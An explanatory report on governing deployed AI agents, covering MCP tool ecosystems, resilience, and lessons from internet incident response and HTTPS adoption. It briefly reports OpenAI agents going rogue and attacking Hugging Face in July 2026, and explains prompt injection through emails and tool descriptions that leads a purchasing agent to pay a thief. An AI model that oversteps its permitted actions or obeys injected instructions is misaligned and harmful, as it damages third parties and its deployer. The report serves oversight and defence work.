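# Governing AI agents after deployment: monitoring, incident response and standards

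## What is an agent ecosystem, and what would make it resilient?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools and acting on other systems. It is usually built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Software called a harness gives the model tools, memory and permissions. The model plans a step, the harness carries it out and returns the result as new text, and the model plans again. An agent ecosystem is the set of agents, tools, services, protocols and organisations that interact.

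Governing agents after deployment means deciding who monitors an agent once it is working on live systems, who can stop it, who repairs any damage it causes and who is told about it afterwards. This is difficult because those systems usually belong to several organisations.

Automation on the internet is much older than language models. Advertising platforms and trading bots have long acted without a person at each step. Tang and Saadé (2026) point out in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* that the operators of such systems fixed the goals and permitted actions in advance, so an observer could mostly list at design time what a system might do and how it might fail. An agent built on a language model, however, chooses its own intermediate steps, and nobody can list them all beforehand.

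### A purchasing agent and the parties around it

A hypothetical furniture maker hands its purchasing to an agent, which reads the purchasing mailbox, orders hinges from a supplier and pays the invoices. The agent reaches the supplier through an agent protocol, a shared set of rules for exchanging messages with tools, users or other agents. Here the protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024 and which is now the most common way to connect agents to tools.

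*MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a paper on the risks of open-source MCP servers, describes how a call works. The supplier runs an MCP server, a small program that offers tools, such as one to check stock, one to place an order and one to fetch an invoice. When the purchasing agent starts up, its harness connects to the server, receives each tool's name and a plain-language description, and adds the descriptions to the text the model reads. When a clerk asks for 400 hinges, the model picks a tool and calls it, the server runs it, and the result goes back to the model. The supplier therefore writes part of what the model reads before deciding what to do, and so does anyone who sends the firm an email. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker tries to control an agent by placing instructions in material it reads.

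Even this small arrangement involves six kinds of party:

- The developer is the company that trained the model.
- The deployer is the furniture maker. It put the agent to work and gave it credentials, the keys, tokens or passwords that let it open the mailbox and make payments.
- The user is the clerk who gives the agent its tasks. When someone runs an agent at home, user and deployer are the same person.
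- The service providers are the supplier, the email host and the bank, whose systems the agent acts on.
- An affected third party is anyone touched by the agent's actions who neither built nor deployed it, such as a stranger whose personal details sit in the mailbox. A service provider can end up in this position too: the supplier does if its invoice goes unpaid.
- The keeper of the protocol maintains the MCP specification. Anthropic did so alone until December 2025, when it donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a subsidiary of the Linux Foundation.

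In practice the list is longer, because one "agent" may have many makers. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) reports on a three-day workshop of thirty experts in Valencia in March 2026. The participants noted that a single deployed agent may combine a base model, a framework that directs it, plug-ins, a search system, stored memory and sub-agents, each from a different contributor. A supervisor may see only the final output when the important step was an earlier tool call, and another company may hold the log of that call. These are expert judgements, and the workshop did not measure how often the problem arises. The furniture maker could face it, because if an order goes wrong inside the supplier's server, the record of what happened is on the supplier's machine.

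### Three settings

How much the furniture maker can do about a failure depends on whose agents its own agent interacts with. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government's industry department, sorts deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

In the simplest setting, one organisation runs every agent. For example, a firm's purchasing agent might pass an order to its accounts agent. An error can still spread from one agent to the other, but the firm can read both logs, change both sets of instructions and switch both agents off.

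Agents may also work among known organisations. Suppose the supplier deploys a sales agent, and both companies join a trading platform with agreed rules and shared infrastructure. Each company now governs only its own agent. The two agents serve companies with different interests, and the furniture maker has to rely on the platform to vouch for a counterparty it cannot inspect.

On the open internet there may be no common rules. If the purchasing agent looks for cheaper hinges there and starts dealing with an unknown seller's agent, nobody vouches for that seller. Reid and colleagues argue for distrust by default in this setting, with every interaction contained and verified. Participants can adopt common standards and build public infrastructure to support them, but no authority obliges them to.

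Most companies seem to be a long way from the open setting. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and in mid-2026 found mainly internal agents whose work a person or a program can check, and customer-facing agents with a narrow task and strict limits. Few organisations had deliberately connected agents to one another, apart from coding tools that start several workers in parallel. These findings cover only a selection of firms at one point in time, and agent use outside industry is less controlled. Consumers can use broad-purpose agents such as OpenClaw without a compliance department's approval, and those agents have begun to appear as "users" of companies' services. Reid and colleagues hold that an organisation enters a setting by choosing to operate there. That seems too simple, because a firm with a public ordering page may already be serving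 strangers' agents without having chosen to.

### What resilience means

Resilience is the ability to limit the damage from a failure, notice the failure, recover from it and learn from it. Suppose a thief posing as the hinge supplier emails new bank details, and the purchasing agent pays the next invoice into the thief's account.

The firm limits the damage if it has capped the agent's daily spending or restricted its credential to a list of approved accounts. It notices the failure if someone compares payments with the supplier's records; otherwise it finds out weeks later, when the supplier asks for its money. To recover, the firm revokes the agent's credential, asks the bank to recall the payment, pays the supplier and checks every other payment from the same period. To learn from the failure, it finds out which step failed, changes it, and tells others who are exposed to the same trick.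 The firm can set a spending cap alone, but it needs the bank, the supplier or the developer for nearly everything after that, so resilience is a property of the ecosystem as much as of any one agent.

This differs from the robustness of a single model, which is how well the model behaves as intended when its inputs are strange or hostile. A more robust model would fall for the false email less often, but the harm a mistake does depends heavily on the model's tools and permissions. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that the underlying model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, while the available tools determine whether that tendency leads to harmful action. An easily fooled model with a tiny budget may therefore be less dangerous than a careful one with full access to the company account.

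Resilience also differs from testing before release, which tries to find failures while they are still harmless. Reid and colleagues similarly distinguish prevention controls, which act before a failure, from recovery controls, which detect a failure under way and limit its consequences. Both kinds depend on what they call foundational controls, such as identity, logging and shared records, which a bank would need, for example, to trace and recall a payment.

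### Why testing cannot find every failure

The case for resilience depends largely on the limits of testing. If Tang and Saadé are right that no one can list an agent's possible actions in advance, no amount of testing can catch every problem. A test then covers only a sample of situations, and the deployer has to guess how well that sample matches real work. Tang and Saadé add that current benchmarks mostly measure capability, accuracy and task completion, while reliability in real operation remains poorly understood.

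The sample also goes out of date. Suppliers redesign their invoices, fraudsters write better emails, and developers replace models with newer versions. Jenkins and colleagues therefore ask when a one-off certification is enough, when an agent needs continuous checking, and who should have the authority to suspend approval after an update.

With MCP, an agent's tools can change while it is in service. *From Glue-Code to Protocols* (2025), an analysis of how agent protocols fit together, describes a standard message by which a server notifies connected agents that its list of tools has changed. This is useful when suppliers improve their services. But suppose the furniture maker tested its agent with three tools, and a month later the supplier adds a fourth for amending payment details. The agent can now do something the firm has never tested, even though the firm has changed nothing. A cautious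 deployer could block new tools until it has tested them, but it would lose some of the convenience that led it to adopt the protocol, and it still wouldn't know whether the supplier had altered the code behind an old tool.

Other failures happen only when agents interact. The Valencia participants observed that agents behave differently when chained together than when evaluated alone, and a furniture maker cannot test its suppliers' or competitors' agents itself. If many firms' purchasing agents run on the same model and react to the same rumour of a hinge shortage, each order may look reasonable while the orders together cause the shortage. Stein calls most such structural risks theoretical so far. Testing before release is still worthwhile, since a failure found then does little harm, but some failures will first appear on live systems, where somebody has to deal with them.

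### How many agents are there?

There is no good count of agents in use, and the best available evidence is about the tools that people publish for them. Stein searched public repositories for MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026 and found 73,338 candidates. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) cite this count in *From TCP/IP to MCP* and note that the internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of hosts (connected computers).

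That comparison uses the number of potential servers. Stein removed duplicates, entries that no one had marked as a favourite, documentation, unrelated code, and entries that listed no clear tools. That left 19,388 verified servers, about a quarter of the candidates, with 177,436 tools between them. Some of the discarded entries may have been working servers, so the true figure probably lies between the two counts. A server is also far easier to create than an internet host was in the 1980s, and Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of the servers that appeared in February 2026. The count is therefore good evidence of how fast people are building servers, but much weaker evidence of how much agents do.

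Stein measured use by downloads, which were available for only 3,854 of the servers and record installations rather than actions. Software development accounted for 90% of downloads, so the typical agent of early 2026 was a programmer's assistant, and purchasing agents are still unusual. The more important trend for resilience is the growth of action tools, which change something outside the agent instead of only reading or analysing. Their share of use rose from 27% to 65% over the sixteen months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same research, counts 46 servers able to make payments in January 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later. Many of them handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse.

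Newer figures are consistent with this but harder to interpret. Island's *Your AI Can Be Given Secret Instructions in Plain English* (2026) reports a scan of 33,563 published server builds with 475,865 tools. Island, which sells security software, may count differently from Stein, so the two totals do not give a growth rate. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level by August 2026, and more than doubled during August. Activity is a more useful measure than the number of published tools, but this figure covers one product, gives no starting number, and comes from the body that looks after MCP.

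Any of these counts would miss many agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) is about agents that run on company computers without the employer's approval. The detector it evaluates looks for configuration files in the user's profile, so it misses MCP servers declared inside individual projects. A company may not know how many agents are running on its own machines.

### The proposal to copy cybersecurity

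OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) called for an "AI resilience ecosystem" analogous to cybersecurity. OpenAI argued that "an entire field of cybersecurity" had protected the early internet, rather than any single policy or company. That field included software, encryption protocols, standards, monitoring systems and emergency response teams. In OpenAI's account, it reduced risk to a level that society could live with but never eliminated it. The company saw a powerful role for national governments in using industrial policy to encourage a similar effort for AI.

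OpenAI has an interest in the matter. In the same post, it argued that almost all deployments of current AI should face minimal additional regulatory burdens, and a resilience ecosystem spreads safety work across many organisations besides the developer. This interest does not make the analogy wrong, but it is a reason to ask who would pay for the ecosystem.

Writing for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, Zaremba says in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it is finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. He also draws on the examples of fire and electricity, which societies made safer with building codes, fire departments and independent testing bodies. The programme's initial areas are engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. They do not explicitly include agents that trade and pay across company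 boundaries, although the work on AI models includes public infrastructure for checking that models are safe in deployment.

Bucknall and colleagues draw a less comfortable lesson from the same history. In their account, the early internet's designers gave security low priority because they were building for a small community whose members trusted each other. Much of the later field of cybersecurity has tried to fix the resulting weaknesses in a network that was already too widely used to replace.

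## How did the internet get its incident response teams?

The small, trusting community that built the early internet faced its first large security emergency on the evening of 2 November 1988, when Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone's help. Morris apparently intended a harmless experiment, but within hours the worm had overloaded computers across the United States.

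No organisation was responsible for dealing with it. The internet had no standing incident response team (often called a CERT or CSIRT) to receive reports of security incidents and coordinate the response. The first one opened five weeks later, and it took most of the next two decades to work out how such teams could cooperate.

### What the worm did

Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, describe how the worm spread. They belonged to a team at MIT that took the program apart. It attacked only VAX computers and Sun workstations running versions of the Berkeley Unix operating system, and it had four ways in:

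- The mail program, sendmail, had a debugging mode in which a sender could address a message to a program instead of a person. The worm used this to send a machine commands, which the machine then ran.
- A service called finger, which looked up users, did not check the length of incoming text. An overlong request could overwrite part of the computer's memory and plant code there.
- The worm guessed passwords, trying people's own names and a built-in list of 432 words. It then tried any password it had cracked on other machines.
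- Administrators and users kept lists of trusted machines that could connect without a password, and the worm followed those lists.

The worm used any of these openings to send a short program, which fetched the rest of the code from the machine it came from. The new copy then looked for more machines to attack.

The worm's damage came from a programming mistake; it destroyed no data and left nothing behind to go off later. Morris had designed each copy to check for others on the same machine, so that one of them would quit. The check often failed when several copies started within a few seconds of each other, or when the machine was already slow. Even a copy that was due to quit made another round of attacks first. Copies therefore piled up until some machines could do no other work, which is how people noticed the worm. Peter Yee, who was at Berkeley that night, recalls in eWeek's *Who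 Let The Worms Out?* that all the computers were getting slower and slower.

### The improvised response

In *Trusting Infrastructure*, a history of incident response from 1989 to 2005, Slayton and Clarke (2020) recount how computer scientists worked around the clock for two days to stop the worm. They emailed and telephoned people they knew, and held meetings over speakerphones. They also had to decide what to believe, since a program that arrived as a fix might be another virus, and a caller who claimed to be from MIT might be somebody else. They resolved these doubts by relying on people they knew personally, and participants concluded afterwards that "the 'old boy' network worked".

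Many sites reacted to the worm by shutting off their email, which Eichin and Rochlis call a serious mistake. The worm had other ways to spread, so it continued inside those sites, while instructions for stopping it could no longer reach them or the sites that relied on them for mail. Some critical messages arrived up to twenty hours late.

By the morning of 4 November, the teams had captured a specimen and translated it back into readable code. The MIT and Berkeley groups feared that somebody would turn that code into something destructive before most sites had fixed the flaws, so they withheld it and published an explanation of how it worked.

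### How firm is the figure of 6,000 machines?

Most accounts say the worm infected about 6,000 machines, or 10% of the internet. Bucknall and colleagues give "over 6,000" and the same percentage, and Tom's Hardware's *On this day in 1988 the Morris worm slithered out* states the 10% without qualification.

Both figures seem to come from a single guess. Paul Graham, a programmer who later founded a company with Morris, has written that he was there when people came up with the statistic. Somebody guessed that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected a tenth of them. The 60,000 was a reasonable estimate for the time. Eichin and Rochlis give approximately that number, and Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, gives "over 60,000". The tenth has no such support, and since 6,000 is 10% of 60,000, neither figure confirms the other. Graham's story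 is one friend's recollection, but it would explain why the numbers are so round. Slayton and Clarke write only of "thousands" of computers, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

### CERT/CC and FIRST

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military research agency that sponsored the internet, wanted a permanent point of contact for the next emergency. It set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) with only a handshake agreement at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The Defense Department announced the centre on 6 December 1988, and the first call came in that night.

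Slayton and Clarke describe a modest start. By the end of the first week, Richard Pethia, the manager in charge, had found four people, all part-time. Some of the original staff had no experience in computer security. Mark Zajicek, an engineer who happened to work for Pethia, answered the phone, took notes and passed them to colleagues who understood the technical side. Georgia Killcrece, Pethia's administrative assistant, heard about the arrangement and joined. She later became a leader in helping other teams get started.

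Most of these people were not in the group that had stopped the worm, so callers had to trust the centre itself. William Scherlis of Carnegie Mellon told Communications of the ACM that the founders wanted a place where institutions could safely share information they might not want to make public.

The founders also expected CERT/CC to be one team among many. A second worm soon showed that the teams would need to talk to each other. In 1989, the WANK worm infected computers around the world on DECnet, a separate kind of network. Scientists at different sites analysed it independently and made small errors, which hid that they were all looking at the same worm.

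In 1990, CERT/CC and ten other teams formed a joint system, which became the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1992. To join, a team needed a nomination from an existing member and approval from two-thirds of the steering committee. It also had to describe whom it served and how it could communicate securely. FIRST aimed to be international, but in March 1993, 16 of its 21 teams were American and the other five were European.

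Teams elsewhere often began after a particular break-in. In 1992, hackers attacked US and European government sites from computers at three Australian universities. NASA subsidised Australia's network connection, so the universities stood to lose money if they couldn't stop the attacks. They asked their government to fund a response team, and when it refused, they started one on a tiny budget.

### RFC 2350 and the Melissa virus

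By September 1996, 23 of FIRST's 59 members were commercial, which worried some of the founders. A company might not want to help a competitor, or might have promised a client to keep an incident confidential. The original members had been able to vouch for one another personally, but they couldn't do that for a fast-growing group of consultants and security firms.

Some of FIRST's leaders therefore tried to write down how a response team should behave, working through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that publishes internet standards in documents called Requests for Comments (RFCs). They held their first session in July 1994 and published RFC 2350 in June 1998. It sets out what a team should tell the public: whom it serves, on what authority it acts, which incidents it handles and how others can contact it securely. This information helps a stranger with an urgent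 problem find the right team and send it evidence safely, but a team's published description can't show that the team will do what it promises.

Nine months later, the email virus Melissa tested these arrangements. It appeared on 26 March 1999 and spread around the world faster than any previous virus. CERT/CC took calls from countries as far apart as Sweden, Qatar, Singapore and New Zealand, and many teams republished its advice. But no word came from large parts of the world, and Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, who helped found Germany's academic team, recalls that "most of the global map was blank". FIRST asked its members how Melissa had affected them, and took almost four days to collect and summarise the replies.

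Kossakowski and Moira West-Brown of CERT/CC drew on this experience in a report that June. They argued that the world needed shared infrastructure for incident response, but that no single organisation was likely to win every nation's trust.

### Why trust was harder to build than technique

Some technical problems had fairly quick solutions. Response teams needed to exchange secrets over networks that hackers might be watching, and in the early 1990s an encryption program called PGP became widely available. FIRST ran tutorials on PGP in 1996 and by 1998 required every applicant to supply a PGP key. A team in Hamburg could then check that a message came from a team in Tokyo, even if the two had never met.

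Even when the message is encrypted, a team that reports a break-in exposes the weaknesses of the people it serves to the recipient, so it needs to know whether the recipient will be discreet and competent. Slayton and Clarke argue that a written standard cannot provide this confidence, because teams also have to trust the people and organisations that apply it.

Europe's teams tried several ways of creating that trust. Their first central coordinator, EuroCERT, ran from 1997 to 1999 and closed after members disagreed about what it should do and some found it too "top-down". In September 2000 they launched Trusted Introducer, a service that checks a team's practices for a fee. By the end of 2001 it had listed 55 teams but accredited only eight, and by 2006 it had accredited 48. Don Stikvoort, one of its founders, calls it a "boundary condition for trust" and says that trust grows between people.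 Similarly, the organisers of a European training course added a social event on Friday night because participants wanted time to get to know each other.

Asian and Pacific teams formed their own body, APCERT, in 2003. A year later, Chinese, Japanese and Korean teams held a joint drill, although nationalist hackers in China and Korea were often attacking Japanese networks at the time.

Slayton and Clarke rely partly on interviews with seventeen early leaders, who may remember friendships better than technical work. Technical work could also be slow. European teams began work on IODEF, a common format for incident reports, in 2000, but the IETF did not publish it as a standard until December 2007. The format had so many options that two teams could use it only after agreeing in detail how to fill it in. In practice, only teams that already trusted each other did so, which means this example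 also supports Slayton and Clarke's argument.

### CVE and coordinated disclosure

Software flaws caused confusion similar to that over WANK. Different companies and response teams could describe the same flaw under different names, so an administrator might not realise that two warnings were about one problem. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) gives each publicly known flaw a single identifier. David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, proposed it in January 1999. MITRE opened the list to the public that September with 321 entries.

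An entry has an identifier, a short description and references to further information. Software makers and other approved organisations can assign identifiers, so one office does not have to process every flaw. CVE-2008-4250, for example, identifies the Windows flaw that the Conficker worm exploited in 2008. An administrator who sees that identifier in a scanner's results, in Microsoft's advice and in a response team's warning knows that all three refer to the same flaw.

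CVE launched only about nine months after it was proposed, but almost eleven years after the Morris worm. It does not fix flaws or show administrators which machines are vulnerable, and a flaw that nobody reports gets no identifier. It also depends on US government funding, which has not always been secure.

Somebody has to disclose a flaw before it can have a public name, but reporting it to the software maker may not get it fixed. The Morris worm exploited sendmail's debugging mode. According to Eichin and Rochlis, several people had told Berkeley about this mode during an earlier release, yet the next release still had it switched on. Publishing a flaw immediately can put pressure on a negligent software maker, but it also tells attackers about the flaw before users have any protection.

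Coordinated disclosure is a compromise. The finder tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a repair (a patch), and they publish the flaw and the patch together, though the patch protects only the people who install it. A response team can act as go-between, especially when a flaw affects many companies. A deadline discourages the maker from stalling. In 2000, CERT/CC began normally publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch was ready. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws, chose 90 days when it started in 2014. The same year, the International Organization for Standardization issued a formal standard for disclosure, about 25 years after the MIT and Berkeley teams faced much the same choice with the worm's code.

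### Information-sharing centres

Response teams mostly served a network, an organisation or a country. But attackers often target one industry, and a bank hit by a new kind of fraud has information that other banks need. In May 1998, Bill Clinton's Presidential Decision Directive 63 encouraged owners of critical infrastructure to set up an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). Financial firms opened theirs in 1999.

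A member reports an attack to the centre, which can remove the member's name and pass the technical details to the other members. Those members can then block the same sender or fix the same vulnerability before the attackers reach them.

Founding the centres was quick, but persuading companies to share information was harder. A company that reports an attack mostly helps its competitors, and it may fear lawsuits or embarrassment. Congress did not give companies broad legal protection for sharing technical signs of an attack until the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, seventeen years after the directive. Small firms may lack the money to join a centre or the staff to use its warnings. The centres also cannot make a member act on a warning, and similar schemes for AI would have the same limit.

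### The Conficker Working Group

By 2008 the internet had response teams on most continents, a catalogue of flaws and a set of industry centres. Yet when Conficker appeared that November, people who mostly knew each other once again improvised the main defence. The US Department of Homeland Security commissioned a lessons-learned report on their effort, the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011).

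Microsoft had released a patch four weeks before the worm appeared, but the security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked it in January 2009. Conficker joined infected machines into a botnet, a group of computers that an attacker can control remotely. Each day, the machines generated a list of 250 domain names (internet addresses such as example.com) and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author could regain control by registering one name from the list.

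Researchers worked out how the program generated its lists, so they could calculate future names and register them before the author did. They pointed these names at "sinkholes", servers that recorded which machines were infected and gave them no instructions. The security company FireEye had tried this against an earlier botnet, Srizbi, but ran short of money and lost control after about two weeks. This time ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, waived its fees, and the three companies that managed .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz helped. A mailing list began on 28 January 2009. By 12 February, the group had registered every Conficker name for the next ten days.

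The author responded with a version that would generate 50,000 names a day from 1 April, including some under more than 100 countries' domains. The group had less than three weeks to win over the organisations that ran those domains. Most cooperated, although some wanted court orders and one accused ICANN of threatening it. The group also missed two names in March, and more machines updated themselves to the new version. On 1 April it blocked every name, but the new version could also pass updates directly between infected machines. A week later, the author used this route to install fake antivirus software.

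The group's job was to contain the worm, and nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed thought it had succeeded. But all fifteen interviewees belonged to the group they were judging, and core members also reviewed the draft report. Nobody knows what the worm's author would have done without the group. The author may have lost interest or been scared off by the publicity.

The failure to clean up infected machines is clearer. A year after the worm appeared, between five and thirteen million computers still carried its early versions. Many members worked unpaid at night and at weekends, the US government contributed little, and some countries' domain operators eventually withdrew. Members recommended that a future group hire two or three staff and agree in advance how to make decisions. Many still doubted that a permanent organisation was the answer, because the next threat might require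 different people.

### Are such accidents useful warnings?

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, argues for welcoming accidents like the Morris worm. It starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that complex systems will inevitably have accidents, however well people manage them. If so, an early accident that does little damage and is easy to investigate is better than a malicious attack later. The worm destroyed no data, and investigators could question its author and study his code. Officials and researchers met five days later to review the incident, and CERT/CC followed within weeks. FAI sees a similar opportunity in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and would rather build the capacity to respond than ban whole categories of experiments.

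CERT/CC's quick founding is good evidence that an accident can prompt action where earlier warnings have failed. Berkeley had received reports about the flaw in sendmail but had not fixed it. But the worm is a single case, and people remember it as a useful warning partly because it did little lasting harm. Cleaning up still cost each site between $200 and $53,000, according to court documents cited by eWeek, and the sites had never agreed to take part in Morris's experiment. Perrow concluded instead that society might need to redesign or abandon some technologies.

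The warning also had a limited effect. It led to a team to handle the next emergency but left the internet's insecure protocols in place, and their replacements took decades to spread. Even the response network still had large gaps when Melissa arrived more than ten years later. FAI accepts that the work was unfinished until 2005 and does not expect there to be that much time with AI.

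## Why did secure internet protocols take so long to spread?

Secure replacements for the early internet's insecure protocols were usually ready long before most people used them. The best-known example is HTTPS, the encrypted version of HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. The IETF published the HTTPS specification in 2000, but in 2017 about half of the most popular websites still did not use it by default.

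### Encrypted web traffic up to 2017

HTTP sends pages as readable text. Anyone who controls part of the route, such as the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, can read or alter a page. HTTPS encrypts the connection and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. For this check, the site needs a certificate, a digitally signed file from a certificate authority. Browsers trust these authorities to confirm who controls a domain name.

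Netscape, which made an early browser, developed the encryption underlying HTTPS in the 1990s. Bucknall and colleagues write that HTTPS then stayed mostly confined to payments, where the card industry's rules required it. Other sites could keep using HTTP with little direct loss to themselves.

The figure of one half comes from *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, for which Felt, Barnes and colleagues tested several lists of sites in February 2017. On a list of 100 popular sites that left out Google's own, 54% supported HTTPS and 44% used it by default, up from 24% a year earlier. Smaller sites were much further behind. Of nearly a million sites, 40% supported HTTPS and about 10% used it by default. (The paper's discussion gives 17% for default use, which conflicts with its results.) Most pages that people opened on desktop computers were still encrypted by then, because the largest sites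 account for so much browsing.

For a small firm, getting a certificate was expensive and tedious. Aas, Barnes and colleagues found in *Let's Encrypt* (2019) that the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 in 2015 for a one-year certificate covering one domain. To encrypt its online catalogue, the furniture maker would have had to generate a cryptographic key, send a request to the authority, prove that it controlled its domain, pay, wait (sometimes for days) and then configure the server by hand. Installation alone often took administrators over an hour, and they had to repeat the work every year or so. A 2013 study cited by Aas and colleagues found that only 45% of certificates were configured correctly, and about 13% were configured so badly that some visitors could not reach the site.

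### Free certificates, browser warnings and a federal mandate

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, removed most of this work. It opened to the public in December 2015 and charges nothing. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge, usually to place a specific piece of text at a given address on the site. If Let's Encrypt finds the text there, this shows that the program controls the site, and it issues the certificate. Nobody has to do anything by hand. The certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage administrators to automate renewal.

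Web hosting companies helped greatly to spread HTTPS. About 200 of them built Let's Encrypt into their systems, so millions of small sites could get HTTPS without any effort from their owners. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) found that Let's Encrypt was reaching the cheaper end of the hosting market in its first year. By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates, and that May the organisation behind it had only thirteen full-time staff.

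In early 2017, Firefox and Chrome began warning people who were entering passwords or card numbers on HTTP pages. Chrome also came to label insecure pages "Not Secure". Google acknowledges in Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026) that people may overlook this label, and that it appears only after the browser has made the connection and exposed their data.

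DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* on 21 October that Chrome by default asks all users for permission before it makes an insecure connection. Nearly 95% of desktop users see no such prompt in a given week. In 2015 the same policy would have interrupted people constantly, and they would probably have learned to click through the prompts.

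The third change was a mandate. The White House budget office required all US federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

Thompson, Acer and colleagues report in *HTTPS by default* (2025) that HTTPS carried 30–45% of page visits in Chrome in 2015 and 95–99% by around 2020, after which growth largely stopped. Bucknall and colleagues credit the three changes with making HTTPS widespread, but the changes overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

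There is good evidence that Let's Encrypt helped HTTPS spread among small sites. Felt and colleagues attribute much of the growth there to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms that added HTTPS. Let's Encrypt explains much less of the growth among large sites. Until 2019, none of the 100 most popular sites used a Let's Encrypt certificate. For those sites, Felt and colleagues point to public demand and to new browser features that worked only over HTTPS. Some of that demand followed the 2013 revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Aertsen and colleagues say these revelations led to an "encryption rush".

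Default HTTPS nearly doubled among top sites in the year before the browser warnings of early 2017, so the warnings don't explain that growth, although some site owners may have expected them. The federal mandate applied only to one government's websites, so its direct effect on the rest of the web must have been small.

### DNSSEC, RPKI and IPv6

Other upgrades to the internet are still far from complete. Bucknall and colleagues give these figures as of October 2026:

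- DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the domain name system, the directory that turns domain names into numerical addresses. The signatures make it possible to detect a false address. DNSSEC dates from 2005, and adoption is still below 10%.
- RPKI protects routing. Networks tell each other which addresses they can deliver traffic to, and the original protocol cannot check whether a claim is true. With RPKI, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed statement of which network may claim them. It has only recently reached 50% coverage.
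- IPv6 replaces IPv4, an older address format with too few addresses for the world's devices. The IETF standardised IPv6 in 1998, and it serves about 50% of internet users.

These percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the protocols. IPv6 is mainly a remedy for the shortage of addresses rather than a security measure, but it shows how hard it is to replace any entrenched protocol. Computers that use only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with those that use only IPv4, so early adopters had to pay for a new system while keeping the old one running.

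DNSSEC and RPKI provide protection only if other parties act on them, a difficulty that HTTPS mostly avoided. A website that adopts HTTPS protects its visitors at once, whatever other sites do, because browsers already support it. Signing a domain name with DNSSEC protects only people whose software or network provider checks signatures, and providers gain little from checking while few names are signed. Similarly, a routing statement signed under RPKI achieves nothing unless other networks reject the claims that contradict it.

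### The economics of adding security late

Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, argued in 2006 that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does. Systems are especially likely to fail when the people who guard them are not the ones harmed by a failure. HTTPS had this problem because the website's owner paid for the certificate while the visitor got most of the protection. Anderson and Moore compared the problem to air pollution, because people who connect insecure machines to the internet do not bear all the harm this causes. Someone who would spend $20 to protect their own hard disk might not spend it to prevent an attack on a stranger.

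They also explain why security tends to come late. A company trying to establish a new platform needs other firms to build products for it, and security measures make those products harder to build. It therefore makes commercial sense to neglect security until the platform has won its market, but by then many people depend on the insecure version.

Replacing that version can be difficult even if everyone would benefit, because the value of a protective technology may depend on how many others use it. In an invented example, suppose that adopting a secure protocol costs every organisation 10 and brings each a benefit of 2 + 20x, where x is the share of others that have adopted it.

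| Share of others who have adopted (x) | Benefit | Net gain if adoption costs 10 | Net gain if adoption costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −8 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 6 | −4 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 14 | 4 | 13 |
| 1 | 22 | 12 | 21 |

At a cost of 10, the first adopter would lose 8, so nobody adopts first. Each organisation would gain 12 if they all adopted, but none can bring that about alone. The benefit equals the cost when the share of adopters, x, is 0.4. Above that share, everyone who has not yet adopted would gain by doing so, so adoption sustains itself and spreads. Below it, adopters lose money and have a reason to give up.

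Cutting the cost to 1 makes adoption worthwhile from the start, since even the first organisation gets a benefit of 2. This is roughly what Let's Encrypt did for small websites. A smaller cut can also help when combined with a mandate. At a cost of 6, the threshold falls to x = 0.2, so a mandate covering a quarter of organisations would be enough to start the spread, whereas at a cost of 10 everyone else would still be better off waiting. A penalty for staying insecure, such as a browser warning that drives customers away, has the same effect as a cut in cost.

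Real organisations differ in how much they gain from security, and some gain enough to adopt it even if others don't. Anderson and Moore give the examples of SSH, which protects remote logins, and IPsec, which encrypts traffic between networks. Both spread widely because a company could benefit from using them internally, without waiting for other companies to adopt them. Fax machines spread in the same way, as companies first bought them to connect their own offices. So a secure protocol that arrives late can still spread widely if it benefits its first users.

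### Automatic software updates

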